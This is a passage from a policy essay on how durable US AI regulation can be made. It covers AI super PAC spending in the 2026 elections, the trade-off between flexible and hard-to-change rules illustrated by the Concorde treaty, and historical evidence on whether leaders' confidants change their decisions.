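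Campaigners have also worked across party lines. In September, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) announced a joint event with Bannon, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher. A teachers' union, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America have endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

### Money in the November 2026 elections

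Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic did not allow its own donations to be spent on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million personally.

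The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and their largest fight was over a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated Bores but still got a member of Congress who may vote for rules it opposes.

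Both networks were more cautious in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was more than $4 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

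Public First had mixed results. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) credits Public First's side with a win in Colorado, where the group spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost his seat. In Alabama, it spent $960,000 to help a Republican through his primary, but he lost in November.

A political group's win rate can overstate its influence, because the group can back candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for the AI super PACs, told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. She argues that much of Fairshake's influence came from legislators' fear of it, and that they now have less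 reason to fear it.

The elections also expose a weakness in Foster's model, which treats a group's budget as its power. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Musk gave Republican causes more than $445 million. Democrats still won both houses of Congress. Money seems to have bought less than usual in a year when voters were angry about AI.

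*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anger over data centres, but the party also did well in races where AI was a minor issue. Supporters of model testing can't count these results as votes for testing, because people may vote against a data centre over its water use without supporting audits.

In the two years from January 2027, Congress may want stricter AI rules than the president does, which would be nearly the reverse of the first half of Foster's model. Organised support would then matter most where it could influence Trump or the Republicans whose votes Congress would need to override his veto. Humans First, whose members Trump has reason to listen to, may help the cause more in that period than another well-funded group with friends in the Democratic Party.

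### Whether organised support can form in time

Sceptics doubt that public concern can compete with companies that have billions of dollars at stake. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in the 1960s. When a benefit is spread over millions of people, each has little reason to work for it, while a few companies facing a large loss will all fight to prevent it. The postponement of the testing order in May fits this explanation well, since a few phone calls reportedly mattered more that morning than the opinions of most Republican voters.

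Defenders of organising can reply that this advantage is greatest when nobody else is paying attention. In November the industry's spending did poorly on an issue voters had noticed. A rule can also create its own concentrated interests, as federal tolerance of cannabis did. An audit company with 500 employees and one line of business would have as much reason to lobby as any developer.

Organising could also turn AI safety into one party's cause, which the other party would abandon when it took office. Foster considers a version of this in which a policy provokes a backlash and strengthens its opponents. In that case an executive policy would not last. This is a real risk because the Democrats' gains may tempt them to claim the issue, and *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes a Humans First platform that many Democrats would find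 hard to support. But AI safety has not yet become one party's cause. Majorities in both parties want more regulation, and Fortune reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI. Public First has a separate arm for each party.

A campaign may also depend on a patron. Public First relies heavily on Anthropic's support, and would be much weaker if Anthropic changed its mind or ran short of money. Unions and churches funded by thousands of members are less vulnerable to losing one backer, but AI is only one of their concerns.

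The hardest problem is that organised support takes time to build. Colorado's cannabis industry had about four years to grow between the second memo and Sessions's attempt to reverse it. The next president takes office in January 2029, little more than two and a half years after Trump signed the testing order. Because that order relies on classified tests and voluntary reviews, it does little to create defenders outside government. An order that required published audits by outside firms would build support faster, because those firms would stand to lose staff and clients if it were revoked. Advocates therefore have reason to use whatever access they have to seek measures that create such supporters, even if the first version is modest.

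Feedback does not favour good policies over bad ones. Auditors who earn their living from a particular test will have reason to defend it even after newer models have made it useless. Foster also worries that groups that grow rich from a policy may use the money to manipulate or bypass public opinion.

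## The case for keeping AI policy easy to change

People who want AI policy to stay easy to change worry about rules that outlive their usefulness. They think this danger is greater in AI than in most fields, because much of what lawmakers believe about AI today may be wrong in a few years. They would risk losing some good rules to be able to remove bad ones quickly.

### What its supporters fear

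Scott Kupor, who co-chairs Trump's AI task force, told Curi that the worst course would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build regulation on it. He thinks rigid legislation could be obsolete almost as soon as it passes.

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, has developed the argument in more detail. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices narrow later ones. One of his examples was continual learning, a model's ability to pick up new skills after its release. Developers might achieve it by giving models a much larger working memory, in which case Ball thinks oversight would need little change. Or they might build models that keep rewriting themselves, which would bring different risks. For instance, a test before release would reveal less about a model that went on changing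 afterwards.

Ball supports some rules. He thinks governments were right to prepare early for quantum computers that could break today's encryption, because both the problem and the remedy were well defined. He opposed SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, but supported its narrower successor, SB 53, in 2025. He changed his mind partly because o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason through problems, convinced him that AI was about to improve quickly.

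David Sacks reportedly feared that a later administration could make voluntary testing mandatory, a concern about power more than knowledge. He was calmer after Trump signed the June version of the testing order. He accepted that officials might try to extend the system, but he pointed to the clause against licensing and said he trusted Trump to prevent that.

Ball was not reassured, and Transformer quotes him as saying that the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". An agency with a test, a threshold and trained staff already has most of what it needs to make approval compulsory. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, quoted in the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), also warned that the process could give future administrations too much leverage over developers.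 Some supporters of regulation agree that the order laid this groundwork, but welcome it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a government benchmark for dangerous models as "the scaffolding that a workable mandatory regime would need".

This fear does not really support keeping policy easy to change. If one president can easily change the testing system, the next can make it stricter. Companies that want testing to stay voluntary need a lasting limit on the government's power, which is as much a commitment as a safety rule.

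### The Concorde treaty

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together, is a better warning about lasting commitments. In November 1962 the two governments signed a treaty to develop and produce the aircraft and to share the work and costs equally. The UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) has seven short articles, none of which lets either country withdraw. The treaty created a committee of officials to supervise progress, but only so they could propose ways to keep the programme going.

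The British left out a break clause on purpose. Owen's *Concorde* (2002) published the recollections of ministers, officials and engineers who worked on the project. One official had asked Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who did most of the negotiating, why there was no such clause. Thorneycroft replied that nobody could begin something so large with the French on the assumption that it would stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, had heard from colleagues that the clause was left out because the French usually backed out. Tony Benn, later the minister in charge of Concorde, also recalled in FlightGlobal that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had little confidence in the French.

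But Britain was the country that tried to leave. A new Labour government took office in October 1964 with a large balance-of-payments deficit and quickly decided to cancel the project. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, told Parliament that the treaty did not require either side to pay compensation if it ended (Hansard, 1964), but France could still sue for breach at the International Court of Justice. The government's lawyers expected Britain to lose, and Jenkins remembered an estimate of £200 million in damages. Denza, who had researched the precedents, said that Britain would have had to cover France's losses. Britain could therefore have paid half the cost of an aircraft that brought credit only to France. In January 1965 the government announced that it would continue with it.

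The Cabinet approved Concorde in 1962 on an estimated development cost of £150–170 million. Later totals range from £1.1 billion to more than £1.7 billion, depending on what they include. Owen puts the cost to British taxpayers at about £880 million, more than four times the damages ministers had feared, though inflation accounts for part of the difference. Ministers had also heard that airlines might buy at least 150. The manufacturers built 16 production aircraft, and only the British and French national airlines took any.

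Historians and participants disagree about how much of this to blame on the treaty. Johnman and Lynch (2002), in *A Treaty too Far?*, stress its legal force, which led officials to argue that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing. Jenkins put more blame on the government's handling of the French. He had thought it foolish to decide without consulting them, but had failed to persuade the Cabinet to change its mind. He later heard "strong and very high-level" hints, which he could not fully verify, that France would have accepted cancellation in early 1965 without going to court. He thought the government could almost certainly have arranged "a quiet funeral" if it had approached the French confidentially at the start. But Handel Davies, an engineer who was close to the French officials at the time, had no doubt that they were ready to sue.

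Jobs also kept the Concorde project going. History of Government's *Concorde’s first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019) recounts a 1969 Cabinet debate in which the attorney general saw a fifty-fifty chance that withdrawing would bring "unacceptable costs". Benn, a Bristol MP, reminded his colleagues that 16,000 people were building Concorde, half of them in Bristol.

By early 1974, British and French officials agreed that the market had virtually disappeared, a fundamental change that could have released both countries from the treaty. In July their leaders nevertheless decided to finish the 16 aircraft, after about 15 minutes' discussion by one official's account. The treaty therefore explains the decision in 1965 much better than the one in 1974, when national honour and jobs probably mattered more.

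Being able to leave easily also has drawbacks. In June 1967 France withdrew from a joint project with Britain to build a combat aircraft, and History Today describes the consequences for the British government as enormous. Britain had some reason to want an agreement that France couldn't easily leave. The treaty is also an extreme case, because Congress can amend an AI law without a foreign government suing for damages.

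### When durability is worth having

A rule that is hard to change is safer from wrongful repeal, but it is also harder to correct. A simple inequality compares the two risks. Durability is worth having when

**p × H > q × K**

where:

- *p* is the chance that someone wrongly repeals the rule if repeal is easy
- *H* is the harm that this repeal would cause
- *q* is the chance that the rule becomes wrong before anyone can amend it, if change is hard
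- *K* is the harm that the outdated rule would cause.

The inequality assumes that nobody wrongly repeals a durable rule and that officials correct a flexible one immediately. Neither assumption is quite true, but the inequality still shows why different rules need different treatment.

California's SB 53 contains two suitable examples. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as in Biden's executive order. The figures below are invented and cover five years.

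| | Duty to report incidents | Fixed compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of wrongful repeal (*p*) | 40% | 40% |
| Harm from wrongful repeal (*H*) | $500 million | $300 million |
| Chance that the rule becomes wrong (*q*) | 10% | 80% |
| Harm from the outdated rule (*K*) | $50 million | $400 million |
| *p × H* | $200 million | $120 million |
| *q × K* | $5 million | $320 million |
| Better choice | Hard to change | Easy to change |

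The reporting duty is unlikely to become outdated because it depends on what happened, such as a model breaking into another company's computers, and not on how the model works. If it did, the main harm would be unnecessary paperwork. Without the duty, officials could learn of a dangerous failure too late to prevent the next one. Making the duty durable would still be the better choice even if these estimates were wrong by a factor of 30.

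The compute threshold will probably become outdated much faster. Developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of training. They can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power when it works on a question, and a training threshold does not count that power. An old threshold could therefore miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones. With these figures, a fixed threshold is worth having only if its chance of becoming wrong is below 30%.

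Ball told 80,000 Hours that compute thresholds would "age really poorly", though he supported SB 53 despite its threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed regulating large developers instead of particular models. The Great American AI Act draft took a similar approach by requiring audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. That revenue threshold will also need updating, but a company's size is easier to measure than the danger of its next model.

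Kupor's objection to static laws is therefore a strong argument against a fixed threshold, but a weak one against the reporting duty. A legislature can make the duty hard to repeal while leaving the threshold easy to change. Statutes are also not always as static as he suggests, since the European Union has already delayed parts of its AI Act.

### Whether easy changes follow evidence

The main reply to this view is that flexibility helps only if policy changes follow evidence. Suppose officials can adjust the compute threshold freely, but make the right correction only one time in four because they are distracted or a developer talks them out of it. Flexibility then avoids only a quarter of the $320 million in expected harm, or $80 million. That is less than the $120 million expected loss from wrongful repeal, so it would be better to make even the threshold hard to change. Flexibility would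 be justified only if officials made the right correction more than three times in eight.

The events of June 2026 give little reason to assume that they would. Ball (2026), in *Leviathan Waking*, describes what happened after Anthropic released Fable, a commercial version of Mythos with strict safeguards. Officials learned of a jailbreak, a way around some of the safeguards, and demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. Anthropic did not, and the government then imposed the export controls. The controls barred only foreign users, but Anthropic could not check which users were foreign, so it had to take both Fable and Mythos offline for everyone.

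Ball compared this to a country that goes, within weeks, from having no drug approval to banning a useful drug indefinitely. He also complained that there was no written policy to criticise. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI appeared to be limiting its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball wrote that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that wants more regulation than he does, also calls the system "a de facto licensing regime".

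The jailbreak was new evidence, so favouritism alone cannot explain the government's response. But adapting policy to new evidence also requires a known procedure, and companies could not tell in advance what evidence would lead to a ban or what would end one.

Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that if modest rules were rejected, the government would still regulate AI later, in an "indiscriminate and panicked" way. The restrictions on Fable fit that prediction fairly well, although a jailbreak prompted them, not the major cyberattack the two had in mind.

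Ball could answer that officials who misuse broad powers would misuse an AI statute too. That risk supports writing narrow laws much more strongly than it supports writing none. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours, argued that starting early also lets lawmakers see how a rule works and improve it before the danger arrives. Ball thinks that democratic governments should mostly react to problems, and that even 60% or 70% confidence in a forecast is too little to justify policies that affect many people. The inequality suggests that the confidence required should depend on how burdensome the policy is, so modest confidence may justify a light reporting duty, while a burdensome restriction needs much stronger evidence.

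### Sunset clauses, reviews and technical standards

Lawmakers have several ways to let a rule change without leaving the decision to whoever has the leader's attention. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A scheduled review requires someone to examine the evidence at set times while the law stays in force. With a delegated technical standard, the legislature defines the duty and an expert body sets the details.

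| Mechanism | What happens if nobody acts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Opponents need only block renewal |
| Scheduled review | The rule continues | Nobody has to act on the findings |
| Delegated standard | The old standard continues | The leader may control the body that sets it |

Sunset clauses work well for permissions. In 1976 the US transportation secretary, William Coleman, allowed Concorde to fly to the United States for a trial of up to 16 months. The airlines wanted to keep flying, so they had a strong reason to show that the flights were acceptable. His successor confirmed the approval in 1978, when officials could judge real flights instead of forecasts.

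A sunset clause favors a safety rule's opponents, because renewing the rule requires the consent of everyone who can block legislation. A president who could not have repealed the rule alone may therefore be able to let it expire. Even popular laws can lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, expired in September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it.

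Under the Great American AI Act draft, the federal override of state AI laws would have ended after three years unless Congress extended it. If Congress failed to agree, the states would have regained their power to regulate, which is safer than a deadline that removes the only rules in force.

Scheduled reviews avoid accidental expiry, and the Montreal Protocol shows that they can lead to real changes, but they don't always do so. Philip Jones, an official who helped run the British side of the Concorde project, told Owen's seminar that ministers considered cancelling Concorde every three to six months for about a decade. In 1973 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the project had lacked break points, stages at which Britain could have chosen to withdraw. SB 53 has a milder version of this problem. A state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions,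 including the one that contains the compute threshold, but the legislature has to make any change.

An expert body can change delegated standards faster because it does not need a new law. Under Trump's testing order, for example, the NSA bases the threshold on cyber capabilities, which Just Security praises as a testable criterion. That threshold could stay useful even if developers learned to build dangerous models with much less computing power.

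However, the NSA's benchmark is classified, and the president can replace the agency's director, so outsiders might never learn whether the NSA changed the threshold because of new evidence or a phone call. The agency could publish the threshold and its reasons for any change while keeping the test questions secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass.

A statute could combine these methods by requiring an agency to review the compute threshold every year, publish the evidence and defend any change in court. The old threshold would stay in force until the agency replaced it. A president's friend could still ask for a looser threshold, but the agency would have to find evidence for it.

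## Whether confidants change a leader's decisions

A president's friends may not change what the president does, although people who worry about their influence assume they do. Leaders choose their confidants, and a leader who dislikes regulation will probably choose people who dislike it too. In that case the leader would have made most of the same decisions alone, and losing a confidant would change little.

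Agreement between a leader and a confidant is therefore weak evidence of influence. Suppose a president follows an adviser's recommendation nine times in ten. If the two would have agreed eight times in ten without ever speaking, the adviser changed only one decision in ten. People who want AI commitments to last should care how large that difference is, and each of the four views implies something about it:

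- People who work through confidants need the influence to be real. They expect policy to shift when the leader's circle changes, even if the leader stays the same.
- Supporters of statutes can accept either answer. If confidants only echo the leader, the law has to restrain the leader, and a better adviser would not help.
- People who build organised support expect confidants to matter little in the long run, because a leader under the same political pressure will find someone else to give the same advice.
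- People who want flexible policy hope that a new adviser brings better evidence. They expect decisions to follow what the adviser knows and not how much the leader likes him.

### Lindemann, Tizard and radar

Lindemann was Churchill's friend both before and after Churchill became prime minister, so his career helps separate the effect of their friendship from the effect of Churchill's power.

In 1935 Churchill, a Conservative MP without a ministry, was repeatedly attacking the government over air defence. Snow recounts that ministers gave him a seat on a new air defence committee, partly to quieten him. Churchill accepted on condition that he could keep criticising the government in public and that Lindemann could join Tizard's technical committee.

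Tizard's committee had already given radar priority. Lindemann wanted more work on detecting aircraft by their heat and on destroying them with small mines hung from parachutes in their path. *Gentlemanly professionals within the Civil Service* (Chaston, 1997) traces the argument through the committee's papers. Notes from October 1935 describe Lindemann "trying to crab radio location" by arguing that an enemy could jam it. Lindemann also took his complaints to Churchill, who repeated them in the other committee. *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee* quotes Tizard telling Lindemann that "the only effect of your actions is to retard progress".

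Lindemann attended for a year. The committee paid for experiments on both of his ideas, and the early results on heat detection were poor. In July 1936 he left angrily, and the original scientific members resigned. The committee met again that October with the physicist Edward Appleton in Lindemann's place, and radar remained its main project.

Historians disagree about how hostile Lindemann was to radar. Snow said Lindemann called the committee's priorities equivalent to treason. R. V. Jones, a physicist who had done the heat-detection experiments for Lindemann, replied in The Times in 1961 that Lindemann's written dissent had complained that radar was given too little priority. Chaston thinks it would be foolish to ignore the meeting notes. Lindemann may have wanted radar and still have used every meeting to promote his own devices. On either account, Churchill's support won those devices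 money and attention, but could not make them the centre of British air defence while Tizard had the trust of the ministers and officials in charge.

When Churchill moved into Downing Street in May 1940, Lindemann brought his own statistical office with him and sent Churchill more than 2,000 short notes during the war (Ruane, 2022). Churchill regularly made the request "Prof 10 lines please." His doctor, Lord Moran, could not imagine him listening to any other scientist if Lindemann had been killed. Moran knew Churchill well, but he was guessing. If he was right, losing Lindemann would have changed a great deal, because nobody could have replaced him.

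### The bombing estimate of 1942

On 30 March 1942 Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, sent Churchill a short calculation of what bombing could do to Germany:

1. German raids on Hull, Birmingham and other cities suggested that each ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless.
2. A British bomber would fly about 14 missions in its lifetime and carry about 3 tons on each, so it would drop about 40 tons.
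3. Britain expected to build about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. Together they would drop about 400,000 tons.
4. If half of that fell on the 58 largest German towns, it would be enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless. About 22 million people lived there.

Lindemann thought there was "little doubt" that this would break the German people's spirit.

Tizard objected that Britain would have only 7,000 bombers and that no more than a quarter of the bombs were likely to hit built-up areas. Those two corrections alone cut the useful tonnage from 200,000 to 70,000. Wilkie's *Massacre by miscalculation* (1994) quotes Snow's account of the dispute. Tizard concluded that the estimate was five times too high, Patrick Blackett independently concluded that it was six times too high, and a survey after the war found that it was ten times too high.

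The claim about morale was also weak. *The Offensive at Risk*, a Government of Canada official history, reports that closer study of the English cities Lindemann had cited found no panic. Air raids had reduced production in Hull and Birmingham by no more than 5%.

Lindemann did not accept that the errors mattered. According to the archive's summary of Cherwell (1942), *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42*, he replied that even on Tizard's low figures, an intensive campaign would be catastrophic for Germany.

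#### Whether the estimate changed the policy

Snow treated the outcome as the clearest case of court politics. He argued that the wrong figures prevailed because their author was the prime minister's friend. But he also told his Harvard audience that he leaned towards Tolstoy's view of history and did not really believe that great men decide events.

The dates support his doubts better than his story. Langworth, in *Frederick Lindemann*, points out that in late 1941 the air staff worked out a policy of bombing whole urban areas, which the War Cabinet approved in February 1942, weeks before Lindemann's note. Langworth writes in Churchill's defence, but the Canadian history also dates the order to 14 February. Lindemann's arithmetic did not look strange to the air force either. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, compared Lindemann's figure for the bombs needed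 with one from Arthur Tedder, a senior air commander, and found only slight differences.

Tizard told the air minister that he did not disagree with the bombing policy, but that it could succeed only on a much larger scale (Tizard 1942, *Extract from a letter dated 20/4/42, from Sir Henry Tizard*). He and Blackett wanted more aircraft for the fight against German submarines, so the practical dispute was over how to divide the bombers. Langworth argues that Churchill's eventual division fully satisfied neither side. He also quotes John Colville, one of Churchill's private secretaries, who wrote that pressure from friends seldom moved Churchill unless the argument itself impressed him.

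Lindemann still bears some responsibility for the policy despite these dates, because he had influenced it earlier. In 1941 he asked an assistant, David Bensusan-Butt, to compare bombing photographs with the crews' reports. Butt found that only about a third of the aircraft credited with attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. Ruane writes that this led Lindemann to press Churchill for attacks on whole cities, which were easier to hit. Butt's statistics, which were sound, may therefore have contributed more to area bombing than Lindemann's bad estimate of 1942.

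The estimate also reached Churchill when it could help the bombers' supporters. In mid-March, according to the Canadian history, he thought bombing was "better than doing nothing" but would not be decisive, and the army and navy were asking for aircraft. Lindemann probably helped Bomber Command keep its share. If he had died that winter, Britain would very likely still have bombed German cities, though perhaps with fewer aircraft.

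#### A clearer case of influence

Churchill's decisions about the atomic bomb are better evidence that Lindemann could change policy. In August 1941 Lindemann summarised for Churchill a secret report that found a bomb was feasible, and Churchill backed a British project. Churchill wrote in 1945 that he would not have put the full power of the state behind the project if Lindemann had not kept him well informed.

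That autumn President Roosevelt suggested that the two countries build the bomb together. Lindemann wanted Britain to have its own bomb, and Churchill rejected the offer. Ruane notes that most other government scientists thought Lindemann far too optimistic about what Britain could do alone, but Churchill did not consult them. A year later even Lindemann accepted that Britain needed a joint project. By then the Americans no longer wanted an equal partner, and Britain had to join their project as a junior partner.

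A different confidant could plausibly have led Churchill to a different decision about sharing the atomic bomb, though he might have hesitated whoever advised him. He had no settled policy on the bomb, whereas in 1942 the air staff already had a bombing policy and a large force built around it. Very few people knew about the atomic project, and the one scientist he listened to disagreed with most of the others.

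### Eisenhower and the nuclear test ban

American policy on nuclear testing in the 1950s allows a different comparison, because the president stayed the same while his advisers changed. For most of his first five years in office, Dwight Eisenhower got most of his technical advice on testing from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and from scientists Strauss favoured. The best known of these scientists was Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb. Strauss and Teller both opposed a test ban.

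In June 1957 Strauss brought Teller and two other physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Mark Mills, to the White House. They told Eisenhower that several more years of testing would let them build "clean" bombs with very little radioactive fallout. Within days Eisenhower was repeating the argument to reporters. He could not easily check it, and most of the officials who could worked for Strauss.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Eleven days later Eisenhower met a group of scientists who had been advising a lower-ranking office on defence. Their chairman, the physicist I. I. Rabi, urged him to appoint a science adviser of his own. In November Eisenhower gave the job to James Killian, the president of MIT. He also moved the group into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Richard Nixon abolished in 1973.

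Eisenhower now heard physicists of Teller's standing disagree with Teller. Rabi argued in late October that a test ban would preserve an American lead in warhead design, and Strauss disagreed in front of the president. Early in 1958 a panel under Hans Bethe, another leading physicist, studied how well the United States could detect secret Soviet tests. In April Killian told Eisenhower that the committee thought a ban would benefit the country.

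On 28 April Eisenhower proposed technical talks to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and agreed that a network of about 180 monitoring stations could detect most explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of treaty negotiations on 31 October. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing that autumn, and none resumed until the Soviet Union did in September 1961.

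Eisenhower had other reasons to act, even though this looks like influence. Fallout frightened people in many countries. On 31 March the Soviet Union had announced a halt to its own testing, which put the United States on the defensive, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to respond. Eisenhower also told Killian in April that Teller's group had never fully convinced him.

If Eisenhower meant that, Killian did not change his mind. Benjamin Greene (2007), in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate*, argues that Eisenhower had been interested in a ban for years and that Strauss's hold on scientific advice had restrained him. On this reading, advisers mattered in both periods. Eisenhower was inclined to take the step, but Strauss made it look technically reckless until Killian's committee made it look defensible.

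The case is also fairly good evidence against the idea that leaders only choose advisers who agree with them. Eisenhower reorganised his scientific advice because of Sputnik, not to gain support for a test ban, and the change in what he heard about testing was largely a side effect.

The new advice was not always right. By early 1959, data from American underground tests showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Teller and his allies used this to argue against the negotiations. But Eisenhower could now hear both sides debate the data, as he rarely could when most of his technical advice came through Strauss.

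### Evidence from deaths and rumours

Single cases cannot show how often people around a leader change policy. Economists have looked for larger samples in which power changed hands for reasons unrelated to policy.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of these deaths is much closer to chance than the timing of elections. An election often follows a bad economy, so growth may change afterwards for reasons unrelated to the new leader.

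Jones and Olken compared each country's average growth in the five years before the leader's death with its growth in the five years after. They looked for changes in either direction, because a good leader may follow a bad one or the reverse, and found that growth changed by more than it normally would over such a period. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in the quality of leaders changes growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is a very large effect.

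Jones and Olken found the effect mainly in autocracies, especially those without parties or legislatures to limit the ruler, and found no clear effect in democracies. That fits Witold Henisz's finding that policy tends to be steadier where the executive is more constrained.

Jones and Olken's study cannot separate the effects of leaders from those of their confidants, because a leader's death usually removes the confidants from power too. If replacing both does not visibly alter growth in democracies, replacing a confidant alone probably does not either. But national growth is a crude measure of a leader's decisions. Trump could sign or abandon an AI testing order without noticeably changing five years of growth figures, and with a sample of 57 deaths, the method could miss effects in democracies.

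Raymond Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001) comes closer to measuring what a personal tie is worth. President Suharto had ruled Indonesia for about three decades, and companies run by his children and friends held valuable licences and monopolies. A consulting firm in Jakarta had rated business groups from 1 to 5 by how much they depended on Suharto. Fisman tracked the share prices of 79 listed companies with these ratings through six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when investors heard bad news or rumours about Suharto's health.

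Companies with closer ties to Suharto lost more in these episodes, and the gap widened when the news was worse. Fisman asked investment bankers how far the whole market would fall if Suharto died suddenly, and they guessed about 20%. He estimated that in a fall of that size, the companies most dependent on Suharto would lose roughly 23 percentage points more of their value than the least dependent.

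This is harder to explain by saying that leaders choose like-minded friends. A ruler who dislikes regulation may reject AI regulation whoever advises him, but he gives his son a monopoly because they are related. Confidants may therefore matter more for favours to particular companies than for general policy. However, the study only measures what investors believed about one autocracy, using consultants' ratings, and does not identify any decision that a friend changed.

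Results for the United States are mixed. Fisman and colleagues later looked for a similar benefit among companies with ties to Vice President Dick Cheney and found none. But in *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (2016), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that financial companies with ties to Timothy Geithner gained about 12% more than expected in the ten trading days after news broke in November 2008 that he would become Treasury secretary. The Treasury was then deciding in a hurry which banks to rescue and how. Personal ties seem to become more valuable in a democracy when officials have unusual freedom to act.

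### When a confidant matters most

The cases suggest that a confidant has the most influence when the question is technical, the leader has not decided, and few other people can reach the leader with a different answer. Roosevelt's atomic offer met all three conditions. City bombing was a technical question, but the air force already had a policy and several services were arguing over it. For years Eisenhower was open to persuasion about nuclear testing, and policy changed after he gained a second source of advice.

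The American testing order of May 2026 fits only in part. Whether a 90-day review would slow developers is a technical question, and Trump had planned to sign, so his general dislike of regulation had not settled the matter. But Bessent and Wiles could also reach him. In those conditions, a confidant would probably find it easier to delay or weaken the order than to stop it. What happened is consistent with that, but it is also consistent with the simpler explanation that Trump read the order late and disliked it.

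Better records could decide between these explanations:

- **What Trump had approved before the calls.** A signed memo or staff notes showing that he understood the 90-day review and accepted it would be strong evidence that someone changed his mind. Notes of earlier complaints would point the other way.
- **The order of events.** If Trump told his staff to cancel the ceremony before he spoke to Sacks, the call cannot have caused the decision.
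- **Who made which argument.** If Musk and Zuckerberg raised the same objections, as some reports claim, the signing might have collapsed even without Sacks.
- **The drafts between 21 May and 2 June.** Dated changes, with the names of the people who asked for them, would reveal who wanted 30 days and whether Trump himself had objected to 90.

Historians may have to wait for records of this advice, because the Presidential Records Act generally doesn't let the public request a president's papers until five years after he leaves office, which would be January 2034 for Trump. He can restrict confidential advice for up to 12 years, until 2041. Even then, the papers may not cover a call to a personal phone unless someone took notes.

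## What happened to technology policy when the patron was gone

Vannevar Bush lost his access to the White House when Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945. Roosevelt's death also left Britain relying on an atomic agreement that he had kept from the officials who would have to carry it out. Other policies that began with one leader's trust had different outcomes. Soviet genetics recovered after Trofim Lysenko, who had suppressed it, lost his patron. India turned away from nuclear explosives after Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri and Homi Bhabha, the head of its atomic programme, both died in January 1966, but it later returned to them. China's 863 research programme continued for 19 years after the death of Deng Xiaoping, who had approved it.

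### Roosevelt's promises to Churchill

In December 1941 Churchill accepted Roosevelt's suggestion that they exchange views on the atomic bomb, but getting the Americans to share their research proved much harder. In June 1942, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the two men agreed to share their atomic research but did not write the agreement down. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks reports that its editors found no official record of them. Kimball (2007), in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*, points out that the lack of a written record allowed the Americans running the project to be ignorant of the promise, or to pretend they were.

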